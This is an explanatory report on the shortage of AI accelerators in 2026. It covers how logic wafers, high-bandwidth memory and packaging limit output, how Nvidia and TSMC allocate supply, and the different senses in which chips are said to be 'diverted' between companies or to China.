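# The shortage of AI chips and their diversion between companies

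## What are AI accelerators, and how do they reach the companies that use them?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models require. Companies train large models on thousands of these chips at once, then run the finished models for users on the same kind of chip. Most accelerators come from Nvidia, an American chip designer. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double the figure from a year earlier. Buyers still wanted more chips than the industry could make.

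Because of the shortage, a place in the delivery queue is itself valuable, and places sometimes pass from one company to another. In the best-known case, the press reported in June 2024 that Elon Musk had redirected 12,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators from the carmaker Tesla, which he ran, to the social media company X, which he owned. Shareholders sued over the move. A separate dispute concerns exports, since some American politicians argue that every accelerator sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. Both disputes depend on who orders accelerators, how early and from whom, and what must be in place before they can be switched on.

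### What an accelerator does

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts all the parameters to reduce that error, repeating the process for weeks or months. The parameters stay fixed when the model runs for users, which is called inference. The chip combines the user's words, encoded as numbers, with the parameters to produce an answer piece by piece.

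Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor (a CPU) handles a few streams of instructions at a time. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how accelerators spread the multiplications over thousands of small cores working in parallel, which makes them several orders of magnitude faster than CPUs at this task.

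The computing power available for AI work goes by the name of compute. People count it in chips, in operations per second or in total operations. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. No chip keeps up its top speed, because it has to wait for data from memory and from other chips, so suppose that it averages 40% of the maximum. Then 12,000 H100s running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, perform

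12,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

With 6,000 chips, the same training run would take about 180 days. A developer that receives half its order can often still train the model it planned, but much later.

### The main families

Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), a type of chip first used for video games. The Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a weaker version for the Chinese market. Blackwell, the next generation, includes the B200 and B300 and still made up most of Nvidia's system shipments in the quarter to April 2026. Rubin is the newest. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had shipped the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet-sized system that joins 72 Rubin GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the platform's sales in its first quarter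 at $20 billion.

Nvidia, the leading firm, supplies about 86% of all accelerators, according to figures that Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled for a study of market concentration. AMD is Nvidia's main competitor in selling advanced accelerators to any buyer. Google designs TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon designs Trainium chips, both mainly for their own data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research institute's estimates of chip production, the chip company Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, while Marvell and Alchip have helped Amazon's design unit with Trainium.

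Chips made for sale change hands more easily than chips made for in-house use. An H100 works equally well for any company with a suitable server and enough electricity. A TPU or Trainium chip usually stays in its designer's data centers, and outsiders mostly use it by renting.

### Logic, memory and packaging

A single AI chip, as the industry uses the term, is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs, prints logic dies on round, twelve-inch silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs between $16,000 and $22,000, depending on the manufacturing process, and each one yields dozens of usable accelerator dies. Smartphone and PC processors are made on the same kind of production line.

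High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sits beside the logic die. It consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed as close as possible to the cores that do the arithmetic. It holds the model's parameters and feeds them to the cores, which sit idle when they have no data. Its capacity limits how large a model one accelerator can hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists 141 gigabytes of HBM for the H200 and 288 for the B300. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so it fits on one B300 but not on one H200. Memory has become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Its share of component costs rose from roughly half in early 2024 to close to two-thirds by late 2025. Only three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

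Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring, which carries data between them over short, densely packed connections. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough of these connections. TSMC does about 90% of this work, according to Akimitsu's figures. A mistake at this stage is expensive because a failed package can ruin a good logic die and good memory.

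Epoch AI points out that an H100 or a B200 needs all three inputs. A factory with plenty of logic dies but no memory therefore can't make any accelerators.

### From the design to the developer

Nvidia designs its accelerators but owns no factory that could make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as the makers of its wafers, lists all three HBM companies as suppliers, and includes Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, traces the same route and describes the finished product as the result of "coordinated capacity reservations" across several companies and countries. Nvidia has to coordinate these reservations because one at TSMC is of little use without matching ones for memory and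 packaging in the same weeks.

Epoch AI's production estimates give a rough timetable for the later steps. The foundry (a contract chip factory) finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator ships. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Packaging begins around eight weeks before shipment, and the HBM must have arrived by then. These figures are modelling assumptions with wide ranges (eight to fourteen weeks for the logic die, for example), and they exclude the time the foundry takes to make the wafer.

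Server makers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, with network equipment to link them. Some, such as Dell and Supermicro, sell under their own names, and others build to a customer's design. The racks go to a data centre, often owned by a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and data centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Developers use the chips to train or run models, but may not own any themselves. Carpinelli and colleagues noted in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had no large data centres of their own and bought their computing from cloud companies. A cloud customer can pay by the GPU-hour (one accelerator for one hour). Large customers more often negotiate contracts in which they promise a minimum spend and the cloud company reserves capacity for them.

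Nvidia therefore divides its customers into direct ones, which buy from it, and indirect ones, which buy through somebody else. Direct customers include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and some model developers. Three of them accounted for 54% of revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia knows only approximately who ends up using its chips, because it has to estimate indirect purchases from order information, product specifications and its own sales data. It believes one AI company generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue that quarter purely by renting chips from Nvidia's customers.

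### When orders are booked, paid for and scheduled

Companies order accelerators in two rounds. First, the designer books factory capacity, which it can do while still designing the chip. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, advises newcomers to approach a foundry during the design phase to reserve capacity, since the leading foundries serve their largest customers first. Cloud companies, server makers and developers then order finished products from the designer. Deciding whose order to fill and when is called allocation, and the designer does this.

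A chip designer commits money before it knows exactly what it will sell. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, according to Epoch AI's tally from Nvidia's accounts. This consisted of $3.8 billion of unused materials, which Epoch AI takes to be largely HBM, $8.8 billion of half-finished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Shilov reported that by November 2026 Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion, more than four times its record revenue for the quarter.

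Misjudging demand can be expensive. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for exports of the H20 to China, and demand for the chip shrank. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer sell and for purchases it had already committed to. A company facing risks of this size has good reason to keep its reservations full and to find another customer quickly if one drops out or is not ready.

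An order mostly gives the customer a place in the delivery schedule. H100s of the same model are interchangeable, so until delivery the supplier can send the next batch to a different address without changing anything in the factory. Redirecting chips is harder once a server maker has built them into a system for a particular buyer. After installation, it requires moving heavy equipment or renting the chips out where they are.

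### Why a delivered chip may sit idle

AI accelerators need a building that can supply their power, carry away their heat and connect the machines to one another. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 12,000 of them can draw up to 8.4 megawatts, not counting the CPUs, network and cooling. Marciniak observes that a shortage of switches, optical parts, power equipment or cooling can delay computing capacity even after the GPUs have arrived. Nvidia warns investors that a lack of data centres, energy or capital among its customers could reduce its sales.

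A company's chips can also easily be due before its data centre is ready. Packaging an accelerator takes about two months. A new American power plant typically waits around five years for permission to connect to the grid, according to the research that Akimitsu cites, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. A data centre can sometimes avoid these waits by finding spare capacity on the existing grid or generating its own electricity. If the building is late, the idle chips lose value as newer and more efficient models arrive. Letting another company take the delivery may then make sense for everyone, but the delay may also be a convenient excuse. Musk said that Tesla's chips were redirected because the building for them was not ready.

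### Three meanings of diversion

Broadly, diversion means that chips or production capacity intended for one user go to another. People use the word for three quite different events.

Order redirection moves a chip order or a delivery slot from one company to another. It can happen even after the chips are finished, and it doesn't change the total number of accelerators in the world. The receiving company gets computing power sooner, while the other gets it later or not at all. The Tesla case is an example. Whether anyone has been wronged depends on the contracts, whether the first company still needed the chips, and who made the decision and for whose benefit.

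Capacity diversion happens during manufacturing, before the chips are finished. TSMC can give a reserved place on a production line to a different customer's design, and a memory maker can promise its HBM to a different buyer, but nobody can turn a finished H20 die into a B300. Capacity diversion therefore changes which accelerators get made. Critics who describe lawful sales to China as a loss to American buyers usually mean that the Chinese order takes up wafers, memory or packaging that could have gone into chips for the United States. This is true only if the input is scarce and the American chips need the same one.

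Smuggling is the kind of diversion most familiar from export control. Since August 2022 the United States has required licences to send advanced accelerators such as the H100 to China, and since October 2023 the requirement has also covered companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese, according to Nvidia's account of the rules. A smuggler gets controlled chips to such a buyer without a licence, for instance by naming a false customer in a third country. The chips may be identical to ones shipped legally. In February 2026 the US government licensed small sales of the H200 to particular Chinese customers, but the same chip sent to the same city without a licence would be contraband. Customs officers and prosecutors handle smuggling, whereas order redirection and capacity diversion are mostly ordinary business decisions that break no export rule, so any challenge to them has to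 rely on company law, contracts or new legislation.

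## Why can chip makers not meet the demand?

Logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging have each been the scarcest input at some point since 2023. Chip makers cut their investment just as demand for AI chips took off. They are now expanding production of all three, but a new factory takes years to build.

### The scarcest part sets the output

Suppose that one chip needs a fraction *l* of a logic wafer, *h* gigabytes of HBM and a fraction *p* of a packaging wafer. If the industry has *L*, *H* and *P* of these inputs in a given quarter, the most it can make is

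chips = min(*L*/*l*, *H*/*h*, *P*/*p*).

Each fraction is the number of chips that one input would allow if the other two were unlimited. Suppose factories have enough logic for 120 chips, enough HBM for 90 and enough packaging for 100. They can make only 90 chips, and the logic for the other 30 goes into storage. Doubling the packaging capacity would not change this. Enough HBM for ten more chips would raise output to 100, but any more would add nothing because the original packaging capacity would be used up. The input that limits output is called the binding constraint, which in this example is HBM at first and then packaging.

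The amount of memory each chip needs also changes between generations. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and its B300 has 288, so one B300 uses as much memory as 3.6 H100s. Memory makers can therefore increase their output greatly while the number of accelerators hardly grows, although each new accelerator does far more work than an old one.

Some parts are faulty, which raises the amount of each input that a working chip uses up. Epoch AI converts chips into wafers with the formula

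logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work).

If a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of the dies work and 95% of packages succeed, the wafer yields about 40 finished single-die chips. Epoch AI's formulas for HBM and packaging wafers also include the packaging success rate, so raising that rate produces more chips from the same supply, whichever of the three inputs is scarce.

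### How the bottleneck moved

Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's supply of each input the four largest American AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

| Input | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM, by value | about 64% | about 85% | 97% |
| Advanced logic wafers | about 7% (all of 2024) | | about 10% (all of 2025) |

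Packaging ran short first. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, dates the problem to 2023. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of that year, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 by the end of 2025. From the second quarter of 2025, the four designers no longer used all of TSMC's packaging capacity, and the shortage shifted to memory.

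Nvidia's new Blackwell chips carried much more HBM than the Hopper chips they replaced. At the same time, the United States restricted HBM exports to China from December 2024. Chinese companies stockpiled memory before the rules took effect, including an estimated seven million stacks from Samsung in that month alone, and then largely dropped out of the market. Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled, from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market nearly doubled, from $18 billion to $35 billion.

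Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM, so the four biggest would take most of it even in a glut, and their large share doesn't prove a shortage. Part of their gain in early 2025 also came from the departure of Chinese buyers. Better evidence for a shortage is that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, as Epoch AI noted in May 2026, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The quarterly estimates of the four designers' share also depend on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual figures, which agree well with those of outside analysts. By those figures, the four designers' share of HBM rose from about 66% in 2024 to about 90% in 2025.

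Chip makers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $19 billion of the increase, rising from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion. Spending on logic rose from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion and on packaging from $4.0 billion to $8.3 billion. The rest went to circuit boards, power parts and similar components. The number of chips grew more slowly than spending, because a typical chip in late 2025 contained much more memory than one from early 2024.

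Logic was less of a constraint in those two years because AI designers used only a small share of it. Makers of phones, PCs and network equipment bought most of the advanced wafers, and Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers together. ("3-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers are newer.) An AI designer that wanted more wafers could outbid a phone company for them, so no new factory was needed. Logic also made up only about 13% of the cost of components at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so paying more for it had little effect on the price of the finished chip.

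AI chip companies can outbid other buyers for wafers only while those buyers still have some to give up. In 2026 all the main accelerator families are moving to the 3-nanometre generation, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. The processors and network chips used with them need the same wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC used only about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025, but since late 2025 it has run the lines at or above their planned maximum, partly by putting off maintenance.

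Some manufacturing capacity could still come from phone chips. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones in 2026 would provide the logic for about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. They add that those chips would still need memory and packaging, so the extra wafers may well end up in storage, like the spare logic in the invented example.

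The order of packaging, then memory, then logic is only a rough guide, because the stages overlap. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues called packaging "tight but easing" and saw little reason for TSMC to build packaging lines for wafers it could not produce. But analysts had reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million because of packaging, and *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) described both wafers and packaging as tight in July. In August, Nvidia named memory as its biggest problem. These accounts are compatible because suppliers try to match their expansion to the other inputs, so the three terms in the formula tend to end up close together. Each designer also has its own contracts, so one may run out of memory in the same quarter that another runs out of packaging.

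### Why supply responds slowly

A chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. Most of the difficulty is in the clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. The number of wafers available in 2026 therefore depends mainly on decisions a few companies made between 2022 and 2024. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so the dip coincided with the start of the AI boom. TSMC's investment did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

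Chip makers had reasons to be careful about expanding. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers cancelled their chip orders because they expected a slump. When sales recovered, chip makers had already given the capacity to other customers, and nearly finished cars sat in factory lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. Customers across the economy then began ordering the same chips twice to make sure of getting some. Chip makers expanded to meet these inflated orders and lost money when the duplicates disappeared.

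When memory prices rise, all the makers invest in new factories, which open together a few years later, and prices collapse. This cycle has repeated many times, and it bankrupted enough of the more than 20 significant producers of the 1990s to leave three main ones. Memory makers were losing money again in 2023 and 2024, and they cut their spending on new factories.

C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real and that a careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. A chip maker that builds too little loses some sales, but much of the damage falls on its customers, whereas it alone pays for a fab that sits idle. So even a company that expects AI to keep growing may sensibly build less than its customers would like.

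HBM also takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, and the ratio is approaching four with the generation introduced in 2026. When a memory maker switches wafers from DRAM to HBM, it therefore gets only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes from them. Switching on a large scale has made DRAM scarce too, and some DRAM prices rose by more than 600% in 2025.

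Those prices have weakened the incentive to make more HBM. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary DRAM now earns margins close to or above those of HBM under existing contracts. AI companies would probably have to offer more than their current contract prices to get additional wafers.

Weaker sales of phones and PCs would free only a limited amount of capacity for AI memory. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought a fall of 10 to 15% in consumer shipments most likely, and estimated that a 10% fall would free only about 3% of the world's DRAM. In a harsher scenario, a 25% fall would free enough wafers to meet roughly a quarter of the year's demand for HBM. The freed memory equals nearly 80% of that demand in gigabytes, but the same wafers would produce only a third as many gigabytes of HBM.

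Meanwhile, each accelerator needs more memory. The later version of Blackwell has 50% more than the first, and Nvidia plans to give Rubin Ultra about four times as much as that. Memory makers once met such increases by fitting more data onto each wafer, but CNAS points out that progress in density has stalled over the past decade. Making more memory now mostly requires more wafers, and therefore more fabs.

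### How short is supply at the end of 2026?

In August 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of revenue in the following year, according to *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because its suppliers could not produce enough. Analysts put the current year's revenue at $411 billion on average, so the missing 30 percentage points would be worth about $123 billion. Martin puts unmet demand in 2027 at more than $100 billion.

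That figure is less certain than it looks, because forecasts are not firm orders and a customer in a queue has the same reason to exaggerate its needs as the companies that ordered twice during the pandemic. The gap has also changed since August. Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, reports that Nvidia raised its sales target for the same year by tens of billions of dollars in November. Either its suppliers have found some of the missing capacity or Nvidia expects to charge more for each system. Higher prices are plausible, since Kress had said in August that memory was costing far more than the company had expected and would cost still more in 2027.

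In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its investment budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget was already a record, at $60 billion to $64 billion. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (Park [박], 2026), a Korean report on the same earnings call. The company now plans to put most of its new capacity into the advanced generations that AI chips use.

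A larger budget might not have helped much, because TSMC cannot get enough machines. Wei complained in June about a shortage of equipment for advanced chips. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that the toolmakers blamed their own suppliers. In December, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth fab in Arizona, Wei told customers that he had no more wafers for them. He pointed out the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and joked that customers should squeeze them instead, "because they did not give us enough tools."

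TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) explains the serious point behind the joke. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on a chip, and a finished clean room can't produce chips until these machines are installed and working. Wei, TSMC's CEO, has an interest in blaming someone else, but ASML also expects to fall short of demand through 2028, according to another TechSpot headline. Nine months earlier, Chiam and colleagues had identified clean-room space as the main obstacle to making more wafers. A fab needs both the room and the machines, so whichever is scarcer limits its output. As TSMC finishes more buildings, the machines become the scarcer of the two.

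Suppliers give widely varying dates for when the shortage will ease. According to Zhang's (张) *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October call, new 3-nanometre fabs should start mass production in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027 and in Tainan, southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2028.

| Company | Product | Date of statement | Outlook | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Logic wafers, packaging | April 2026 | Supply can meet demand in 2027 at the earliest | CNAS |
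| TSMC | Logic wafers, packaging | October 2026 | 2027 will be tighter than 2026 | Park |
| Micron | HBM and other memory | December 2025 | Well short for the foreseeable future | CNAS |
| SK Hynix | HBM and other memory | By May 2026 | Shortage could last until 2030 | CNAS |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 2026 | Short of demand through 2028 | TechSpot |

TSMC's date slipped within six months, even though the company was building faster than ever. When the shortage ends depends on demand as much as on supply, and suppliers can only guess at demand. *台积电季度净利润创新高* (Zheng [郑], 2026), another Chinese report on the October call, reports that Wei conceded he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. A slump in AI spending could end the shortage well before 2028, but it would also leave the chip makers with the empty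 fabs they fear.

### Are chips or electricity the tighter limit?

Many people in the industry have argued that electricity limits AI more than chips do, and the long waits for grid connections in the United States give them a good case. CNAS considers chips the tighter limit in 2026 but agrees that power was the most common obstacle in 2024 and 2025.

Companies have named different bottlenecks within a few months of each other. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025. OpenAI's leaders said in early 2026 that their limit had shifted from power to chips. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth", and its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory in particular in March.

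Such answers can all be true because the number of accelerators a company can run is the smaller of the number it has received and the number its data centres can power. Suppose that company A has 100 chips and power for 60, while company B has 40 chips and power for 90. A runs 60 chips and is short of power, while B runs 40 and is short of chips. Together they have 140 chips and power for 150, so chips are the tighter limit overall, yet 40 of A's chips sit idle for lack of electricity. If A passed those 40 to B, all 140 would run instead of 100.

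Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the supply of chips limits the industry as a whole more than the supply of power does. A power shortage would leave finished accelerators in warehouses and suppliers with spare capacity, but suppliers appear to be turning customers away. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and did not get it. Google reportedly could not reach its production target for the year because it had not secured enough manufacturing capacity. Companies that install Nvidia systems told Martin of waits as long as a year, although one supplier that had stocked up in advance could ship certain models within weeks.

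On the October call, TSMC said that it doesn't simply accept its customers' plans. It makes its own estimate of how many chips they can really use, based on their finances, their progress in building data centres and their access to power. That estimate still exceeded what TSMC could supply. This is the best evidence available that chips are a tighter limit than electricity, since the estimate already allows for the power shortage. However, TSMC wanted to calm investors at the time, after a sharp fall in Asian chip shares.

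Other evidence is weaker than it appears. CNAS lists statements by executives at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon that they are short of supply or capacity. Most of these statements would be equally true if the companies lacked powered buildings rather than chips. Rising rents for older accelerators don't settle the matter either, because anyone who rents a chip also rents the electricity and the building around it. CNAS also has a stake in the answer, because its case against selling chips to China depends on chips being scarce.

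Whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit also depends on where companies can build data centres. CNAS points out that executives who say it is chips are already counting on data centres abroad. If the United States stopped exporting chips to friendly countries, American companies would have to find the power at home, and electricity could become the main obstacle again.

The shortage of electricity can also worsen the shortage of chips later. A cloud company that would like 80,000 accelerators in two years, but expects to have power for only 50,000, will probably order 50,000. TSMC and the memory makers will then plan fewer production lines. If the company later finds more electricity, perhaps by installing its own generators, it will want the other 30,000 chips at once, but the lines to make them will not exist. CNAS describes this effect but does not estimate its size. If the effect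 was large, worry about electricity in 2024 and 2025 helped cause the shortage of chips in 2026.

TSMC now builds such expectations into its planning. It has sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and data-centre construction. If the team is too pessimistic about the American grid, TSMC will build too little capacity. Because a fab takes two to four years to build, TSMC's customers would then be short of chips between 2028 and 2030.

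## Who gets accelerators when there are not enough?

AI chips have become more expensive, but not by enough to bring orders down to what their makers can fill, so the makers have to choose between customers. TSMC and the memory makers choose between chip designers, and the designers then choose between buyers.

### Why the highest bidder does not always win

Paying more does secure some capacity. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, some TSMC customers have offered double the usual price (*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026). But most capacity is already committed. CNAS points out that chip and memory makers often sell under long contracts, so a newcomer may be unable to get supply at any price. By the spring of 2026, customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre production through 2028 and all of an Arizona fab that TSMC had not begun to build.

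TSMC also has reason to turn down a high bid. It reserves capacity for Apple and other customers with a long record of steady orders, even at lower prices, as insurance against a collapse in AI demand. Suppose an AI company pays 150 a year for a place on the production line but stops ordering after two years, while Apple pays 100 a year for five years. TSMC earns 300 from the AI company and 500 from Apple, though it could make up the difference if another customer took the empty place.

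A customer can take on some of this risk by paying in advance. The supplier then gets the money before it builds and, depending on the contract, may keep it if the orders never come. A high price for wafers in 2026 is less useful to the supplier, because it does little to cover the loss if the new factory stands empty in 2029.

### How suppliers choose between chip designers

IFP estimates that Nvidia has reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected packaging output. Broadcom and AMD have the next-largest reservations, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. Google, which orders its packaging through Broadcom, reportedly asked for more in late 2025 than TSMC could provide.

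In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang, who then ran Nvidia, whether its reservations of supplier capacity were its main defence against competitors. Huang agreed that other companies would find them hard to match. He said suppliers build factories for Nvidia because they know it can sell whatever they make. Large sales therefore help Nvidia reserve more capacity, which lets it sell more the next year. A smaller designer with an equally good chip can't promise a supplier the same volume.

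Some of this depends on trust. Huang said that Nvidia and TSMC have no legal contract after almost 30 years of business, and that they settle matters by "rough justice". He presumably meant that they have no general agreement, since Patel cited almost $100 billion of purchase commitments by Nvidia to foundries, memory makers and packaging companies.

Even Nvidia can't get all the memory it wants. In June 2026, GMT8 Press (2026) summarised a report by the market research firm TrendForce that memory makers initially planned to give Nvidia too little of the low-power memory that its systems use alongside HBM in 2027. Nvidia halved the amount in its next Vera Rubin module so that it could ship more modules. According to IFP, Nvidia also reportedly cancelled its new gaming GPUs for 2026 and planned to cut production of some existing ones by 30 to 40%, which would free memory for AI chips.

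### Paying suppliers to expand

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia announced deals with six suppliers. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes them as reservations at nearly every stage of production. Three of the six make substrates, the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server. Nvidia wants two and a half times as much substrate capacity within three years. Yang's (杨) *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, gives these terms:

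| Supplier | Product | Nvidia's part | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Japan | Substrates | Prepayment of several billion dollars | Triple the capacity of one plant, with output rising from early 2028 |
| Unimicron, Taiwan | Substrates | Reservation agreement | First new output in the second quarter of 2027, full output in mid-2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, South Korea | Substrates | Partnership with a new supplier | Immediate supply from existing lines, then a new factory |
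| KYEC, Taiwan | Chip testing | Prepayment of $1.1 billion | Mass production at a new American site in April 2027 |
| Amkor, United States | Packaging | Joint expansion in South Korea | Over 300% more capacity for interposer wafers by the end of 2028 |
| SPIL, Taiwan | Optical parts that link chips | Joint expansion | A fifteenfold increase by mid-2027, then double that by the end of 2028 |

In July, Nvidia agreed to prepay Amkor for more packaging capacity in the United States as part of a $1.5 billion agreement (Chip Scale Review, 2026). In November, it added Kinsus, a Taiwanese company that plans to expand its substrate capacity "dedicated to NVIDIA" more than 3.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028. AMD has also paid for suppliers to expand. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, sees chip companies competing for control of manufacturing as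 well as on chip design.

If Ibiden would not have built its new lines without Nvidia's money, Nvidia takes no substrates from AMD or Google by reserving them. Competitors could still lose later if Ibiden's engineers and equipment suppliers are too busy with Nvidia's lines to build any others. The immediate supply from Samsung Electro-Mechanics comes from existing lines, so unless those lines were idle, some other customer gets fewer substrates.

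### How Nvidia chooses between buyers

Huang told Patel that Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, but that a customer joins the queue for finished products only by placing a purchase order. Nvidia then fills the orders "first in, first out". If a customer's data centre isn't ready, or the customer lacks some other part, Nvidia may serve someone else in the meantime to keep its own products moving.

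Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder and never raises a price it has quoted. An auction would probably earn Nvidia more in the short run. But a company planning a data centre needs to know what the chips will cost, and a customer that feels exploited has more reason to buy from AMD or design its own chips. Nvidia can still charge more for new orders, and some of the system builders who spoke to Martin in September expected it to do so.

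Outsiders can't check whether Nvidia follows its queue. The exception for unfinished data centres also gives it a lot of freedom, because a building may have enough power for half its chips in March and for the rest only in June. Nvidia could deliver everything in March to a customer it likes, make another wait until June, and describe both decisions as judgements about readiness.

According to one well-known story, Musk and Larry Ellison of Oracle begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. Huang told Patel that the two men had dinner with him but did not beg, and that they "just had to place an order". That may be true, but even if Nvidia fills orders in sequence, buyers who know when to order have an advantage. In February 2024, when cloud companies brought in 40% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Fortune (2024) quoted Huang as saying that these companies had a clear view of Nvidia's future products,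 quantities and delivery times. With that information, a cloud company can plan its buildings and place its orders early. A business that wants a few servers on its own premises is in a much weaker position, and may face the waits of up to a year that system builders described to Martin.

### Why orders overstate demand

According to Fortune, Huang also had reason to reassure his customers because buyers who suspect favouritism may order more than they need. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed this behaviour in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) and called it the rationing game.

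Suppose a supplier has 100 chips and two firms, A and B, need 80 each. The supplier divides the chips in proportion to the orders. If A orders *a* chips and B orders *b*, and the two orders add up to more than 100, then

A's share = 100 × *a* / (*a* + *b*).

| A orders | B orders | A gets | B gets | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 160 |
| 160 | 80 | 67 | 33 | 240 |
| 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
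| 160 | 160 | 50 | 50 | 320 |

If both firms order only the 80 chips they need, each gets 50 of the supplier's 100. If A doubles its order, it gets about 67 and B gets 33. B can get back to 50 by doubling its own order, but then neither firm has gained anything, and the supplier has orders for 320 chips, twice what the firms need. To get all 80 chips, a firm has to order four times as many as the other. They can't both do that, so if exaggerating carried no penalty, at least one firm would always want to raise its order.

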